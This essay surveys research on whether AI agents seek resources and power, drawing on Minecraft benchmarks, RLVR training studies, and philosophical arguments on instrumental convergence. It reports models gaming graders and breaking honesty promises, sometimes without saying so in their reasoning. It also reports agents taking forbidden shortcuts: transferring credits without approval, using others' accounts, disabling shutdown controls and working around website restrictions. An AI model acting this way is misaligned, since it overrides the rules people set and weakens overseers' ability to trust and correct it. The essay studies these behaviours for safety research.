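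Models sometimes lack the knowledge a task requires. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes *SciCrafter*, an April 2026 benchmark in which models must build redstone circuits that light a set of lamps in a given pattern. A redstone signal loses one unit of strength per block and dies out after 15. A device called a repeater restores it, but adds a delay and works in only one direction. In one failed circuit for 32 lamps, backwards repeaters left 24 dark.

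The models ran inside Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and could test their circuits up to 50 times per task. The table shows success rates in percent over 25 tasks, each run eight times:

| Model | Alone | With hints | With hints and a "scientist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.0 | 52.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5 | 51.0 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.0 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

The hints named something to investigate, such as the direction of signal flow, without giving the answer. The "scientist" was a second agent told to run controlled experiments and record what it found. Even with both, no model solved any task at the hardest of the five levels.

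Gaining information is a standard example of an instrumental goal, yet these models did much better when someone told them what to find out. This is mild evidence against the idea that capable agents will seek whatever helps them. But the models may have lacked the skill to notice what they didn't know, in which case we can infer little about what a more capable model would do. The hints may also have worked partly by reminding the models to experiment.

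Models also did better at choosing materials than at putting them in the right place. *MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, August 2026) gave models 723 building tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 met the material requirements 84.5 percent of the time and the shape requirements 55.8 percent, while people scored 97.8 percent on materials and 99.2 percent on shape. The model scored 96.3 percent on building the parts in a workable order, such as columns before the roof, and people scored 90.0 percent.

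### Capability in late 2026

Newer models have since overtaken the ones scored above. *Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark, tested navigation, the biggest source of failure in MineExplorer. It used 30 real places that players had rebuilt in Minecraft, including Midtown Manhattan and Buckingham Palace. An agent had to visit 2 to 12 places in order, using screenshots, a map and code it wrote itself. The game kept running while the agent thought.

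GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6 percent of the 180 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9 percent. Slightly older models did much worse, with Claude Opus 5 completing 50.6 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 43.9 percent. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, completed 23.9 percent.

If these gains carry over to ordinary worlds, navigation should be less of an obstacle to gathering. GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on diamonds with a file-based memory suggests that they might. Cao and colleagues did not test gathering. Their agents faced no monsters and had nothing to collect. They played in Adventure mode, which stops players from breaking most blocks, so they could not enter buildings by breaking windows.

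## Which account better predicts frontier agents

When players on a shared server mentioned needing gold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reportedly set out to "maximize" it. At least three explanations fit that behaviour, and they fit equally well when an agent at work takes extra money, computing power or access:

- Planned gathering: the agent takes what its reasoning lists as necessary for the task. Anyone who knows the goal, the rules and what the agent already has can work out what it will take.
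- Reward-trained gathering: the agent takes things out of habit, because similar actions led to reward during training. To predict what it will take, one has to know its training environments.
- Reward-shaped reasoning: the agent does work out what it needs, but training on reward has changed how it does so, including what it counts as success. Its plan may look sensible and still aim at a good score instead of what the user wanted.

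The three explanations lead to different behaviour in three situations:

| Situation | Planned gathering | Reward-trained gathering | Reward-shaped reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new goal | The agent takes what the new goal needs | The agent takes what earned reward before | The agent takes what it expects a grader to look for |
| A blocked route | The agent finds another permitted way, or stops and reports the problem | The agent repeats its usual steps or stalls | The agent looks for any way to produce a finished result, even a forbidden one |
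| A finished task | The agent stops | The agent carries on while the situation looks the same | The agent stops once the result would pass a check |

The table's columns overlap more than they appear to. An agent that plans well but gives little weight to rules would also take a forbidden route when the permitted one closes. One broken rule therefore does little to show which account predicts better, and the most useful experiments change one condition at a time.

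### Models that reason and learn from results

Voyager was a simple case because GPT-4's weights stayed the same while it played. Today's frontier models reason in text before they act, and developers also change their weights by training them on the results of tasks. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, describe a widely used version, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program checks the answer, for example by running code against a set of tests. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the average score:

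J(θ) = E[f(y, y*)]

Here θ is the weights, y is the model's answer, y* is the correct answer, f is the checking program, and E is the average over many problems.

The program checks only the answer, but when the answer is correct, training makes the model more likely to produce all the text that led to it, including the reasoning. If a model tends to succeed when it responds to an error by looking for a way around it, training will make it reason that way more often, including on tasks where it should stop. Such a model is planning, and it has also learned a habit of planning in a particular way.

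The planning may not be visible. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning.

### New goals

Small agents that learned only from reward can fail badly when the goal or the surroundings change. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts two cases of gathering learned this way. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but in a place with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another trained where trees were plentiful, so it learned to chop them as fast as it could, and in new environments it destroyed the forest.

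Language models do much better, because they can read the new goal. It is harder to tell whether they pursue the goal itself or the approval of whatever grades them. Both motives usually lead to the same behavior, since a good grader rewards what the user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader.

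Højmark and colleagues trained each copy further on its own set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced the same coding task, which the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. The researchers used documents instead of a line in the prompt because a capable model might take an odd preference in a prompt as a sign that it was being tested.

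They applied this to checkpoints, saved copies of a model at different points in training, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, with about 300 attempts per figure:

| Checkpoint | Grader believed to reward finishing | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
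| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was working out what would score well. It had learned that preference from documents alone, without being rewarded for acting on it. A habit of finishing tasks can't explain the last row, because both copies had the same training history and the same task. Planning for the developers doesn't explain it either, since each copy leaned towards the grader and away from OpenAI's leadership.

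The pattern extended beyond promises to 14 coding evaluations, in which Højmark and colleagues gave the models beliefs about trivial style choices, such as whether the grader likes double quotes. The models' tendency to side with the grader rose over the run, while their preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little. Training a separate open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

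On evaluations designed to bring out grader-pleasing behaviour, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in their reasoning in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but acted to please it in 39 to 42 percent. In at least some transcripts, therefore, they acted to please the grader without mentioning it in their reasoning.

These were unfinished models that the public never used, and safety training might have changed the result. If it did not, asking an agent for iron would be a simple test. An agent like the late checkpoint would presumably collect as much iron as it expected a checker to count, whether or not the player needed that much.

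### Blocked routes

In Minecraft, an agent that lacks a pickaxe can usually make one, but in an office the only remaining way to get something may be against the rules. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built seven such jobs for agents that work through a computer terminal, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team is running out of cloud credits. The agent can scale down services and ask for an extension, but it also has a tool that moves credits from another team, a transfer that requires the finance department's approval. In others, the shortcut is to use somebody else's more privileged account or to disable the controls that will shut a machine down.

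Ten models did each job three times in each of eight variants, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program decided whether the agent had taken the shortcut by inspecting the state of the system afterwards, so nothing depended on the agent's own account. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues counted 86 shortcuts, or 5.1 percent, after adding two cases by hand. They fell unevenly across the variants:

| Variant | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
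|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut (the baseline) | 4 |
| Same, and the agent is under observation | 6 |
| Same, and success is critical | 4 |
| Same, with existential stakes added | 3 |
| Rules are vague | 14 |
| Rules permit the shortcut | 17 |
| Rules permit the shortcut, but it is useless | 1 |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, and the official procedure can't succeed | 37 |

Blocking the official procedure raised the rate most, by 15.7 percentage points. Permission raised it by 6.2 and vague rules by 4.8. Telling the agent that the job was critical made no difference.

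The two variants with permission best distinguish the three accounts. An agent that grabs resources out of habit should do so whether or not they help, but the models took the useless shortcut once in 210 runs and the useful one 17 times. When Z.ai's model GLM-5.1 found its team 500 credits short, it moved exactly 500, as an agent that plans its gathering would.

The order of events also fits planning. Other language models reviewed the 86 cases and classified 83 as shortcuts taken to complete the task. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official procedure first.

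But GLM-5.1 was planning to finish the job, and the user had also asked it to follow the rules. On the same blocked task, GPT-5.5 reported that the team was still short of credits and left the job incomplete, as a plan that included the finance rule would have required. Reward-shaped reasoning could explain GLM-5.1's choice, because an automatic check usually rejects a report of failure just as it rejects a wrong answer. A model that gave the rule little weight would act the same way, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

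The logic of the task does not alone determine whether an agent takes a shortcut. All ten models faced the same goals and obstacles, but Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. Something in the models, most likely their training, determined how much weight a rule received. The goal and the inventory would have been enough to predict how many credits an agent might take, but not whether it would take them.

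Whatever habit training instilled was easy to change. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reran the two Gemini models on the three jobs with the most shortcuts, with the official procedure blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A general reminder to report obstacles reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did a specific statement of the rule. An approved form for reporting that the job was blocked also reduced it to 4 of 18, and the other 14 runs ended with an accepted report. The samples are small, but a strong habit should not change this much after one sentence is added to the prompt.

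The 5.1 percent figure is not an estimate of how often agents break rules at work. Two of the eight variants permitted the shortcut, and they supplied 18 of the 86 cases. The jobs were also short and affected no real people.

Anthropic reported in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken similar unintended actions on real websites, including some of the US government's. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The incidents show that the blocked-route problem is not just a product of contrived tests, but they don't show how often agents stopped when they met a restriction.

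### Whether more reward training makes it worse

If reward training produces these tendencies, one might expect more of it to strengthen them. Højmark and colleagues found this in o3, but Alparslan and colleagues found nearly the opposite in OLMo-3, an open model. Its developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, so outsiders can track how a tendency changes from stage to stage.

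Alparslan and colleagues gave 76 prompts to 16 checkpoints of the version with seven billion weights. The prompts describe situations that invite instrumental behaviour. In one, the model manages a project that has fallen behind, and its boss may replace it if he finds out. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of such behaviour, and the table gives the percentage that scored at least 0.5:

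| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 600 | 31.6% |
| RLVR, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate of instrumental answers rose early in the reward training, then fell to less than half its starting level. Between the first stage and the last, 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental answers and 3 started. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 2 percent of the time. In a larger version of the model, with 32 billion weights, the rate fell from 35.5 to 22.4 percent.

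Alparslan and colleagues suggest that checking maths and code gives a model little incentive to acquire resources or preserve itself, so this kind of training may narrow its behaviour. That is plausible, but their measurement scores what a model writes about an imagined situation, not what it does. Its six categories are evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deception, so none covers gathering resources. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 69 percent of answers on average, and on 55 percent at the peak, little better than chance.

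The 1,024-token limit (tokens are word fragments) could also matter. If later checkpoints reasoned longer, the limit may have cut off some answers before they reached anything a judge would count.

A direct attempt to repeat the o3 result on this model also failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the method of Højmark and colleagues to Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. So reward training can produce reward-seeking, but does not always.

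The variety of the training may explain the difference. Working out what the grader rewards helps in every environment, unlike a narrow skill such as fixing one kind of bug. *Physics of RL*, a post that uses a simplified mathematical model, hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, even a very rare tendency to reason about reward can become dominant if the training is varied enough.

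Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, restates such arguments in terms of quantities that researchers can measure during training. It likewise predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere. This would explain the two results if o3's training was more varied than OLMo-3's, but the make-up of o3's training is not public.

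A reward can also spread behaviour that it never mentions. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread through a population. In its simplest form:

change in the trait's share = Cov(w, z) / average w

For each attempt at a task, z is 1 if the attempt shows the trait and 0 otherwise, and w is how strongly training favours the attempt. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when attempts with the trait tend to do better than the rest.

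Suppose an agent attempts a task 100 times and first requests extra computing power in 20 of those attempts. If it succeeds in 60 percent of those and 40 percent of the others, it succeeds 12 times with the request and 32 times without it. Training that copies only the successes, with no reward for the request itself, raises the share of attempts with the request from 20 percent to 12 in 44, or 27 percent. The formula gives the same increase, 0.032 / 0.44, or about 7 percentage points.

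*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports this effect in a small simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt. Reward depended only on an action's hidden quality. Traits became more common if they were positively correlated with quality and rarer if they were negatively correlated with it. The second effect may have occurred late in OLMo-3's training, if answers full of scheming were also worse.

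This makes it harder to choose between the habit and planning accounts. The agent in the example might request computing power because it has reasoned that the task needs it, or because the request has become routine. A researcher could test this by giving the agent a task that needs no extra computing power and checking whether it still requests some, much as *Instrumental Choices* does with its useless shortcut.

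### Finished tasks

Agents that gather by plan should stop when they have enough. The closest test of this in language models is in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), where models managed a simulated stock portfolio. Each agent's permanent goal was to keep the carbon emissions of its holdings low, but it first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a set size. It then had to notice that this temporary goal was complete, return to the permanent one, and sell the high-emission stocks it had bought.

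Arike and colleagues measured drift by comparing each run with a baseline run in which the agent had only the permanent goal:

drift through action = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ is the share of the available budget the agent put into low-emission stocks, with b for the baseline and e for the test. If the agent invested 80 percent this way in the baseline and 60 percent in the test, the score is 0.2. A second score, drift through inaction, measures how much of the old high-emission portfolio the agent failed to sell.

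Claude 3.5 Sonnet never kept buying the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after as many as 64 rounds of profit-seeking. Its only serious lapse was a score of 0.72 for inaction, after the longest profit phase and with emails and news stories encouraging it to pursue profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds without such pressure. Across the four models, all from 2024, failing to sell was more common than continuing to buy. An agent that behaved this way in Minecraft would stop mining iron but keep carrying the surplus, even when instructed to put it down.

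The drifting agents appeared to act out of a habit they had formed during the run. When Arike and colleagues erased the transcript of the profit phase but kept the portfolio, a longer profit phase no longer led to more drift. Replacing the transcript with filler of the same length also removed most of the effect. Many examples of buying profitable stocks seem to have led the models to keep buying them, without any change to their weights.

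The planned-gathering account therefore predicts the behavior of the best of these models well, but it predicts the weaker models' behavior only while their transcripts are short. The explanation doesn't involve either kind of reward training. VPT would probably keep mining diamonds after its first pickaxe, and erasing a transcript wouldn't change that because the habit is in its weights. Newer models may well handle the switch better, but the same test on a 2026 model would also need a version in which the agent learned the temporary goal through reward.

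### Whether power-seeking follows by default

The argument from instrumental convergence, that resources help with almost any goal, assumes an agent that plans. Tarsney formalizes the argument by describing an agent's power as the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A more powerful agent has more lotteries to choose from.

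He then imagines an agent whose goals are random. If a choice leaves every old option open and adds a new one, the agent is more likely to make it than refuse it. If the choice improves the agent's prospects in every direction, as more money, energy or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly make it, whatever its goals are.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that such results are trivial, since an ability to achieve one's ends with no drawbacks is useful by definition. Tarsney answers that they also imply, less obviously, that an agent will accept some loss or risk to reach the more powerful position.

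Real choices usually close some options and open others, and in those cases we often can't use the argument to predict what an agent will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 percent, leaving the other nine at about 8 percent each. An agent that likes all but one outcome should rule out the bad one, which guarantees an outcome it likes. An agent that likes only one outcome should raise the chance of that outcome to 25 percent, because ruling out a different one would raise it to only about 11 percent. Neither choice is more powerful for every agent, so we can't predict which one an agent will make without knowing something about its goals.

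Tarsney concludes that the argument is most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Almost any goal would then favour taking that power. Where many agents compete and seeking power is risky, as in human society today, knowing that power is useful may help us relatively little in predicting what an agent will do.

Thorstad accepts that power is useful but disputes the inference from that to catastrophe. He separates three claims: that some things would help agents with many different goals, that agents will therefore pursue those things, and that they will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an agent could need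 wood and still leave a player's tree house alone.

He also challenges a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that many later formal arguments build on. The theorem shows, roughly, that most ways of shuffling rewards among the states an agent can reach favour keeping options open. Since a switched-off agent has no options, most shuffles favour avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad's first objection is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. His second uses a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents should choose Dreamland because it offers so many options. If they would, the danger is easy to fix, but if they would recognize the trick and avoid it, then counting options does not predict what agents do.

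His remaining objection is that nobody draws an agent's values at random. Most ways of shuffling a kind person's values would lead them to rob old ladies, but that doesn't mean a kind person is likely to rob anyone. Training likewise pushes a model towards some values and away from others.

This last objection also applies to Tarsney's random agents, and Tarsney acknowledges that he has given no reason to think real AI systems will have random goals. He also considers agents with an aversion to seeking power, and replies that if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction. Thorstad would answer that we do know something about the agent, because we know how developers trained it.

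The experiments support Thorstad on that point, but the fact that a model's values came from training is reassuring only if the training rewarded the right things. Two of the ten models in *Instrumental Choices* never took a shortcut, so a capable agent need not take one. But training without safety measures gave o3 a strong tendency to orient towards the grader.

Thorstad also cites what language models say. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sound moral reasons. This shows that the model understands the objection, but an agent can understand a rule and still break it. The late o3 checkpoint sometimes broke its promise after acknowledging the conflict in its reasoning. In *Instrumental Choices*, the agent had opened the relevant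 policy or a document containing the rule before 69 of the 83 shortcuts that served the task.

Thorstad's doubts about scale still stand. Moving 500 credits between two teams is a minor offence, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against users. Tarsney replies that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent system seeks power would be "more than enough to worry about". He adds that it would be most useful to know how often such a system seeks power when its chance of success is small and failure has serious consequences for it. The experiments on today's agents don't come close to measuring this, because in most of them the shortcut worked and had no downside for the agent.
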